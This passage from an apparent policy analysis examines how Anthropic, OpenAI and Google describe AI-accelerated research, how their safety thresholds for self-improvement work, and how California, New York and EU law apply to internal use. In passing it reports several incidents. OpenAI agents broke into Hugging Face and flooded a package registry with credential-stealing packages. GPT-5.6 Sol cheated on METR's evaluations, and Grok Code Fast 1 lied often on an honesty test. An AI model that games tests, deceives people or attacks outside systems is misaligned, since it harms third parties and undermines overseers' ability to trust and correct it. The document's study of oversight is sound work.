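Ball's two essays of February 2026 are the fullest statement of the view that names are secondary, although they argue about policy and offer no theory of wording. Ball is uncertain how quickly AI will improve and describes a mild and an extreme scenario. In the mild one, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the extreme one, superintelligence arrives between a few months and two years after automated research begins in earnest. Ball thinks that even the mild scenario has large consequences for policy, so officials can act before deciding whether to call the process engineering or an explosion.

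Ball wanted only limited action. In Hyperdimensional, he wrote that Americans relied mainly on faith in the labs. At the time there were no safety or security standards for frontier models, no required tests for AI that other AI had engineered, and no specific limits on what labs could do with the products of RSI. Yet he opposed introducing such standards, because he doubted that officials could design them well and thought a bad attempt would probably make safety worse. He also expected advanced AI to change what standards could achieve and what they should require. For instance, a rule that a person must read every change to the training code might slow a lab down for a year, then become pointless once reliable automatic checks existed, or impossible to follow once people could no longer keep up with the code.

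The California and New York laws that mention internal use require large developers to document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Some critics object that developers choose their own safeguards. Ball sees this as partly a strength because nobody yet knows which safeguards are best, and worries more that no one verifies whether developers follow their plans. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the California law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, the two sides could only argue about it online.

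Ball compares checks on AI labs to the auditing of company accounts. Private firms audit public companies' accounts against common principles, which a private non-profit board writes under a federal regulator's oversight. If the law made Walmart publish its income but there were no auditors, investors would have little reason to trust the number. Ball puts the average audit fee at under 0.1 per cent of a public company's revenue. For AI, he proposes private expert bodies, under federal oversight, to check and report on whether labs keep their own public promises on safety and security. These bodies could also advise the government on what automated research means for jobs and national security. The proposal might not need a new law, because an insurer could refuse to cover a lab that failed the check.

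The comparison with accounting is weakest on standards. Accountants audit a company against rules set by others, but Ball's verifiers would begin by checking each lab against its own rules, so a lab with modest promises could pass easily. Ball hopes the verifiers would help develop common standards over time. He also warns that the checks could become box-ticking, that the industry could capture the verifiers, and that the cost could keep new companies out. He has some stake in the idea because he is an unpaid adviser to one verification institute and owns a small share of an AI insurance start-up.

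METR's work with Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial of the proposal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

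This episode helps Ball's argument, because an outsider with access caught a misleading phrase that debate about the term RSI would not have exposed. It also shows that wording matters to verification. By Cotra's account, Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if the doubling is plausibly due to AI. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" therefore placed the company just below its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use that July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

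Anthropic set the terms of METR's access. METR took no payment and could disclose that redactions had been made, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion but much less of the evidence behind it. A verifier with legal powers might overcome these limits, but lawmakers would have to grant those powers, so what persuades them to act would still matter.

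On this view, interests and events affect regulation more than vocabulary does. In June 2026, Anthropic adopted the strongest available description and asked for a way to slow frontier AI down. Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because competitors would never agree to one. In the following months, METR found that Anthropic was speeding up. The strong language did not restrain Anthropic, though it may have influenced others.

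Events are harder to separate from how people describe them. Lambert traces the growing alarm at OpenAI and Anthropic to employees watching thousands of agents work productively around them, and mentions incidents such as OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. But he also says that a culture already anxious about AI had prepared employees to take these experiences as signs of something much worse. He saw the same events and thought the step from there to human extinction was "very religious".

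### Where the three views disagree

Critics who accuse the labs of hype and those who accuse them of hiding behind dull language both think that wording influences the public and lawmakers, but they disagree about which wording misleads. Only those who think regulation depends mainly on verification, interests and events expect the choice of wording to make little difference. The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

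| Point in dispute | Industrial language helps AI escape oversight | Industrial language is accurate | Wording makes little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labs say | They use milder words with regulators than with investors | They exaggerate, especially when raising money | They may say either; outsiders need access to check it |
| What triggers the law | Duties depend on how a company describes its work | Duties should attach to dangerous applications, and a self-improvement trigger would catch ordinary engineering | Duties depend on measurable conditions that stay the same under any name |
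| Whether self-improvement can be defined | Well enough to mark where stronger safeguards begin | Not usefully, because progress is a continuum | Perhaps not, but auditors can check specific commitments without a definition |
| What governments do | They promote the work as productivity and overlook the risk | They rightly treat it like other software development, unless hype misleads them | They respond to incidents, competition and lobbying |
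| Whether wording moves people | Yes, and plainer talk of self-improvement would raise support for oversight | Yes, and such talk spreads needless fear | Only slightly, compared with what people see happen |

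## What the leading labs say, and how their own thresholds classify it

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published essays saying that their work was leading towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI's product pages and safety documents describe the same work in other terms. Unlike an essay, a safety framework can oblige a company to add safeguards or stop development. It therefore matters whether the essays' strong terms, such as RSI, also appear in the frameworks, and what they mean there.

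### Anthropic's essay and its evidence

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, is about RSI, but much of its evidence is about output. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit share before its coding agent launched in February 2025. On these figures, Claude accounts for at least nine-tenths of the eightfold rise in code per engineer.

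In March, Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Other tests come closer to research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold speedup as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

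In a separate project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

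The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the company's best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. How Claude would compare with researchers in ordinary work depends on how often they choose badly, which this test does not measure.

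Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expects it would do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company would mostly change which company leads. Fortune reported this under a headline in which the company "urges a global pause" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*), a stronger position than the essay takes.

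Anthropic was preparing to go public, so prospective investors and lawmakers could read the same strong language in the same week. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise recursive self-improvement with lawmakers over the following months. Anthropic would have little reason to do this if it wanted regulators to see only a productivity tool.

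Google fits the escape hypothesis better. When asked about self-improving AI, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, preferred to talk of a continuum, and he acknowledged that his position affected his choice of words.

### What OpenAI tells different readers

OpenAI's language varies more with the audience. Its product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model to customers in industrial terms, as an ordinary commercial product. It advertises "the best model for software engineering to date" and quotes a customer who praises Astra's code for needing fewer revisions before it is ready to use.

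OpenAI used the stronger term, recursive self-improvement (RSI), with lawmakers. Its blueprint for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), says that today's systems show early signs of RSI, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". That definition is wide enough to cover any coding assistant that saves an AI researcher time. In a later policy text, OpenAI used the heading "Preparing for recursive self-improvement" for a passage on the "fully autonomous" kind, in which AI systems independently drive successive generations. These two meanings are very different, so a reader who saw only one text could easily misjudge how far OpenAI thought it had got.

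OpenAI gave the general public its fullest account on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

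In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, so this is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than total human working time. In Fortune, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but OpenAI had measured running time, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

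Researchers also differed greatly in how much they used agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. "Researcher" here covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' work by stage of research, from deciding what to study to reporting the results. Writing code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the work. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

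OpenAI qualified these figures. Each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expects bottlenecks to keep overall research from speeding up as much as the individual measures suggest.

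OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely, and that whether to proceed should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It also argued that it and other companies should be "required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". This request is hard to reconcile with a strategy of hiding the activity, but it is fairly undemanding, because a duty to report progress does not limit that progress. In a commentary on the June blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that metrics for RSI do not exist yet, and that OpenAI had compressed years of work on evaluation into single sentences.

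OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in an essay published the same day, "An Alien Mind". According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn saw a tension between this and Pachocki's view that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them.

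### How a threshold turns words into duties

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI Self-improvement". A tracked capability must create a plausible, measurable and new risk of severe harm, with effects that would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. For each category, it describes a High and a Critical level, tests its models against them, and lists the safeguards each level requires. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

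In April 2025, OpenAI added a category named "self-improvement" to its policy. Self-improvement had previously been part of a broader category called model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict.

The High level nevertheless uses an industrial comparison. A model reaches it when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against what those researchers could do in 2024. The Critical level is "fully automated AI R&D". OpenAI says one sign of it could be a superhuman research-scientist agent. Another could be a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.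 OpenAI's example is four weeks, which implies that such an improvement took about 20 weeks in 2024.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The requirements at the High level are much lighter and vary by category. For biology, a High rating requires stronger security and protection against misuse before release. For cybersecurity, it requires both, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement, it requires only the stronger security, although OpenAI also expects to have made significant progress by then on the safety work it would need at Critical.

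As a result, a High rating for self-improvement would have changed little for OpenAI's recent models. GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, was already rated High in the other two categories, and Astra, released in September, was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the stronger security controls applied to both anyway. Keeping these models below High in self-improvement would have spared OpenAI almost no new duties. It would have avoided some publicity, but OpenAI had already told lawmakers in June that it saw early signs of RSI.

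A Critical rating would restrict OpenAI far more, though perhaps less than the word "halt" suggests. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, where the framework uses the same wording. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published eleven days later, said that many Astra workloads were still paused, but that some training and testing met the company's new security requirements and continued. Customers were getting the model by early September. The framework requires OpenAI to stop until it has specified safeguards that meet a standard OpenAI itself writes.

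Researchers also moved computing power to other models. *Research acceleration* shows that the share of reinforcement-learning hardware going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after the new restrictions, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall. That shift may be acceptable when the concern is cybersecurity, since the other models are less dangerous. But a halt on self-improvement would be meant to slow the research itself, so it would achieve little if slightly weaker models carried on with the same work.

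OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. It attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to Astra's possible cyber capability, which falls under a different threshold category from self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that rapid progress in its internal research "added urgency", but its post did not mention self-improvement, although the company had talked openly about RSI.

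### A research intern below the High threshold

OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) that none of the three models reached High in self-improvement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reached the same conclusion about the stronger Astra, three days before the company announced the research intern.

Both judgements rest on the same five tests. The most realistic one uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05 per cent), a score OpenAI placed below its indicative threshold for High. In the other tests, models write fast low-level code for the company's own hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, choose data and methods to improve an existing model, and enter machine-learning competitions. Astra beat GPT-5.6 at training the small model,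 but OpenAI noted that this doesn't show it can design and run training at frontier scale.

These tests measure what a model can do on set tasks, while the definition of High concerns the effect on everyone in the research organisation compared with 2024. *Research acceleration* contains more relevant evidence of that effect than the self-improvement tests do, because it covers how much researchers use agents, what they use them for, and how successfully.

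By September OpenAI had at least five labels for AI's part in its research, and only two of them carried duties under its framework.

| OpenAI's label | What it takes | Status in September 2026 | Duty under the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Early signs" of RSI | AI speeds up AI development | Present | None |
| Automated research intern | AI does well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days | Reached | None |
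| High self-improvement | AI has the effect of a strong mid-career assistant for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Not reached | Stronger security |
| Automated AI researcher | AI advances research under human supervision | Goal for March 2028 | None |
| Critical self-improvement | AI fully automates research | Not reached | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

The definitions can explain why OpenAI had an intern but no High rating. High requires the equivalent of a mid-career engineer, and an intern is more junior. It also requires a benefit for every researcher, but according to the spending figures, some researchers used more than ten times as much as others. An assistant that needs help with more than half of the half-day tasks it completes may also not count as "highly performant".

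The same definitions would also have allowed the opposite rating. Few managers would call someone an intern who could finish work that takes a skilled researcher several days. At 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, the agents would also match one mid-career engineer assisting each researcher if they did about a third as much in an hour as the engineer would. OpenAI doesn't say how the two compare. It also had reasons to want to reach the intern goal but not High, since reaching the intern goal on schedule was a public success and reaching High would have been a warning. There is no sign that it misapplied its definitions, but they left it a good deal of discretion.

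### Anthropic's numerical threshold

The threshold in Anthropic's safety framework involves a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company said it was just below that threshold, although its researchers had estimated in March that AI let them produce about four times as much.

Both statements can be true. Suppose AI makes a share p of the work four times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then takes (1 − p) + p/4 of the original time. The pace doubles when this equals one half, which happens when p is two-thirds. A fourfold gain would therefore leave Anthropic below its threshold if it applied to 60 per cent of the work and put it above if it applied to 70 per cent. The essay mentions that human review, one part of the work, has not kept up with the growing amount of code.

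A numerical threshold is easier for an outsider to challenge, as METR did. To challenge OpenAI's High level, an outsider would first have to decide how much a mid-career assistant contributes. Even with a number, Anthropic had to decide how to measure progress and how much of the change to attribute to AI, and near the threshold those choices determined whether it had been crossed.

### Late, hard to measure and self-certified

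The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's Critical level is a forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which appeared after the release of GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. It argues that the threshold would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress before the halt, which the post rounds up to about three years. At twice the pace, which is Anthropic's figure, it would produce one year's worth. The post assumes, generously, that research would settle at five times the old pace instead of accelerating further. The other sign of Critical, a superhuman research scientist, would by definition appear only after AI had overtaken the best human scientists.

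Anthropic's lower threshold, a factor of two against OpenAI's five, does not by itself show that its policy is stricter, because strictness also depends on what each company must do when it reaches its threshold. OpenAI must halt at its threshold, and a company might reasonably set the threshold for stopping higher than the one for a warning. But OpenAI's warning level requires only stronger security. The self-improvement category has no step between that and a halt at which the company must, for example, slow down or keep more people involved in the research.

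The post also argues that nobody could tell when OpenAI had crossed the threshold. The framework does not define a "generational" improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or give a number of months. Outsiders struggle to measure even simpler quantities. The research group Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pre-training algorithms become more efficient has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range.

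METR's later work at Anthropic weakens this objection. The margin of error in that work suggests that an evaluator with internal data could probably tell a fivefold acceleration from a twofold one, but not from a fourfold one. OpenAI would have to give an evaluator access to its internal data and specify which measure counts.

The third complaint is that OpenAI assesses itself. According to the post, outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement, the only tracked category without an external evaluator. The company can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. It would have to acknowledge this publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and determine for itself that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk.

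OpenAI partly met the complaint with its next model. The self-improvement section of the GPT-5.6 card includes a summary of an evaluation by METR. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, cheated on METR's software tasks unusually often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment, so METR did not consider its time horizon measurement robust. METR relied on other results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR thus gave an outside opinion on something close to the Critical level, but OpenAI still decided the High rating alone. The self-improvement section of the Astra card, published two months later, lists no external evaluator.

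Not everyone thinks the lower threshold, High, is lax. When OpenAI published the framework in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High level for self-improvement "not too high", on the grounds that models below it are not frightening in this respect. That assessment came more than a year before agents were running for longer than OpenAI's researchers worked, and it does not address the criticism of the Critical threshold.

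On self-certification, the strongest response from inside OpenAI was close to agreement. Kahn reports that Pachocki wants the labs' voluntary frameworks, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to become mandatory and be enforced by third-party auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Mandatory enforcement would not help much if the text stayed this vague. An auditor deciding whether Astra was worth a mid-career assistant would, like OpenAI, have no stated way to compare the two.

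### The public word and the binding category

Anthropic and OpenAI both openly use the self-improvement description alongside the industrial one, often in the same document, and cite lines of code and agent-hours as the evidence for RSI. OpenAI used stronger language with lawmakers than with customers, roughly the reverse of what the escape hypothesis predicts. Google, whose tone is milder, is the main exception among the large labs.

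But OpenAI means different things by self-improvement in its June blueprint and in its binding Preparedness Framework. In the blueprint, RSI means that AI speeds up AI development, and OpenAI sees early signs of it now. In the framework, a model "capable of recursively self improving" is one that fully automates AI research, and OpenAI would have to halt development if it had one. The company can therefore warn publicly about RSI without being near the point where its own rules would restrict it. Since OpenAI openly calls the binding category self-improvement, any escape from oversight comes from where it set the threshold, not from a euphemism.

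A third document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, separately addresses compliance with particular laws. When OpenAI introduced it, the company gave a non-exhaustive list of the areas it covers, which included cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but not self-improvement. The framework defines loss of control as an inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, so a model that tripled the pace of research while following instructions would not obviously qualify. The legal force of such documents depends on the statutes behind them.

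There are innocent reasons for these differences. A company should need more evidence to stop its research than to write a blog post about it, and a policy that took effect whenever AI saved a researcher some time would have halted OpenAI years ago. The harder case will be OpenAI's goal for March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. OpenAI's Critical level requires full automation, a superhuman researcher or a sustained fivefold pace, so the company could announce that it had built the automated researcher and still correctly report that it had not reached that level.

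## Whether laws in force depend on how the work is described

Suppose a lab runs 10,000 AI agents that design and test changes to its next model. The lab used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model behind the agents and has not released it to anyone. The lab earned $2 billion last year. One internal document calls the agents a developer productivity platform, and another calls them a system that is building its successor. If the escape hypothesis holds for existing law, the lab's duties should depend on which document a regulator reads.

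The main laws are California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026), New York's RAISE Act (in force from 1 January 2027), and the European Union's AI Act. Whether they cover the lab depends mostly on facts that the description doesn't change. Wording matters more once a law applies, because all three leave the developer to assess much of its own risk, and the American laws also let the developer write many of the rules it must follow.

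### Computing power and revenue

California defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A lab that uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The lab with 10,000 agents meets both tests regardless of how it describes the agents.

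New York now uses the same two tests. The law firm Cooley's guide *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The original act measured a developer by its spending on computing and also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a frontier model. The amended act dropped both provisions.

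Wording has almost no effect on whether a model crosses these thresholds, but engineering does. A lab could distil its best model into a cheaper one, keep that model under 10²⁶ operations, and use it to run its agents. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, raises a related problem in the proposals for amending SB 53 that accompany *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Public data do not show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above the threshold. LawAI also expects more efficient algorithms to produce models that outperform today's best while staying below the threshold.

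Under the revenue test, a start-up with hardly any revenue could tell investors that it was building self-improving AI, train a model above the threshold and still have no duty under California law to publish a safety framework or report on internal use. It would have to report serious incidents, and publish basic information if it released the model.

The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and its description of the model could be part of that argument, but the Commission decides.

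California's lawmakers seem to have wanted definitions that companies could not interpret to suit themselves. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify them.

### What the American laws ask about internal use

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Internal use therefore never counts as deployment, so the lab does not have to publish a transparency report about its agents, whichever description is used.

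California instead covers internal use in separate clauses. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The framework must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York has copied the reporting duty, though according to Cooley, a different schedule there needs the regulator's agreement. None of these clauses depends on what work the model does.

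The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Faster AI research is not on this list, so the lab might not have to report a speedup alone.

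The description can still affect what the lab looks for. A team that thinks it is running a productivity platform will probably check whether the code works, while one that thinks it is building a successor has an obvious reason to ask whether the agents could hide something in it. The law requires a summary of "any assessment" but does not prescribe what the assessment must contain. LawAI points out that a developer can therefore limit what the state learns by assessing internal risk less thoroughly. The developer would still have to do whatever its own framework promised.

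The summaries could help show whether labs use milder language with regulators than with investors, but they are confidential and exempt from public records requests, and only a few officials can read them. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure.

Duties to report incidents depend more on harm than on how the developer describes the work. In California, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model if it causes death or bodily injury. It must also report a model that, outside a test, deceives the developer to subvert the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does. The usual deadline for reporting is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

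After the Hugging Face break-in, an executive order in California called for a wider definition of reportable incidents. LawAI recommends listing observable events that must be reported whether or not anyone is hurt, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls. It also wants quarterly reports on risks from automated AI research, an activity that SB 53 does not currently mention. New York may be able to move sooner because its law lets a new office in the state's financial regulator consider additional reporting requirements without returning to the legislature.

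### A model that never leaves the company, under EU law

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The lab in the example has not released its model, so on a literal reading it has no such duties. LawAI calls the Act's application to models used only internally "less certain" and notes arguments that the Act applies more broadly.

Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, supports both sides. It exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it then states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release.

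The lab's wording could matter here. The same agents sound like an ordinary internal process if the lab calls them a developer productivity platform, and essential to a product if it calls them a system that builds its next commercial model. A careful regulator would look at the work the agents do, which is the same in either case, but the recital does not define "essential" and the lab would get to present its case. This is the clearest point in the three laws where the industrial description might keep a lab outside the rules.

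When LawAI wrote, after the incidents of summer 2026, the Commission's guidance had not removed the uncertainty. The Commission had clarified a separate issue, what counts as a "serious incident". The Act defines a serious incident by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, which would probably exclude many cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

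The Hugging Face break-in shows how the duty to report an incident can depend on whether a model has been released. OpenAI said that the internal model behind most of the attack was "not intended for public release", and LawAI thinks that this model could not have triggered a duty to report on its own. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, during the incident. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a proper report then had to cover the internal model too. OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

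For models covered by the Act, the EU rules address automated AI research more directly than California's do. A provider can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. The Code's safety chapter treats loss of control as a systemic risk that could arise from a model autonomously creating or improving other models. It also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider. A signatory with a covered model would still have to address the subject if it called its agents a productivity platform.

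### Stated purposes and research exemptions

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are models set up for some use. According to LawAI, the split arose because lawmakers first wrote the Act for systems with specific purposes, then added a section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Whether a system counts as high-risk often depends on its "intended purpose". The Act bases that purpose on the provider's instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales material, so an advertisement can affect which duties apply. The rules for systems can also cover a company's own use of a system within the EU.

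Neither of the lab's descriptions matches a use on the Act's high-risk list, but the list includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If the productivity platform also scored the lab's human engineers, and the documentation named this as a purpose, the platform could become high-risk. The lab could therefore have a duty under the industrial description that it would not have under the self-improvement description, because building a more capable successor is not on the list.

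The research exclusions could have a similar effect. The AI Act does not apply to models and systems that a provider develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research and testing before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. A system described as designing its successor sounds more like research than one described as a productivity platform, which sounds like something already in service. A lab seeking this exemption would therefore do better to use the first description, even though it is more alarming. The lab would still struggle to show that research was the "sole purpose" of a model it also sold to customers.

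New York avoids this problem by exempting particular institutions. According to Cooley, the exemption covers Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and accredited colleges and universities in the state that are doing academic research. A company does not qualify by describing its work as research. California has no comparable exemption.

### When a company's own policy becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court may then have to decide what a vague phrase in the framework means.

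New York's original act would have limited this dependence on company policy. It prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required an independent audit every year. The amended act contains neither rule.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, to describe two cases in which a company's description of a model affected how it applied its own rules. In one, xAI published a framework in August 2025 that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half of the time on an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. This happened before SB 53 took effect, but it is close to what the escape hypothesis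 predicts, because an accurate industrial description took a model out of a safety rule.

The other case concerns Google, which promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6 per cent on one reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later added that it had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had probably already been running on the new model. SB 53 leaves a similar judgement to developers.

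Companies also decide which of their policies to make binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, separate from its voluntary safety policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for legal compliance, separate from its Preparedness Framework.

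The legal document covers internal use only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. It mentions self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control, but the tiers OpenAI uses to grade this risk describe how capable, autonomous and deceptive a model is, not how much it speeds up research. The promise to halt development if a model fully automates AI research is in the Preparedness Framework instead. California may therefore find that promise harder to enforce, even without OpenAI renaming any of its research. However, SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

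### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Dean Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that it was the company's first release after SB 53's transparency rules took effect. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that its team had used early versions of the model to improve the training of later ones. Although the model had been used in its own development, the argument in this first public test of the law was about cybersecurity.

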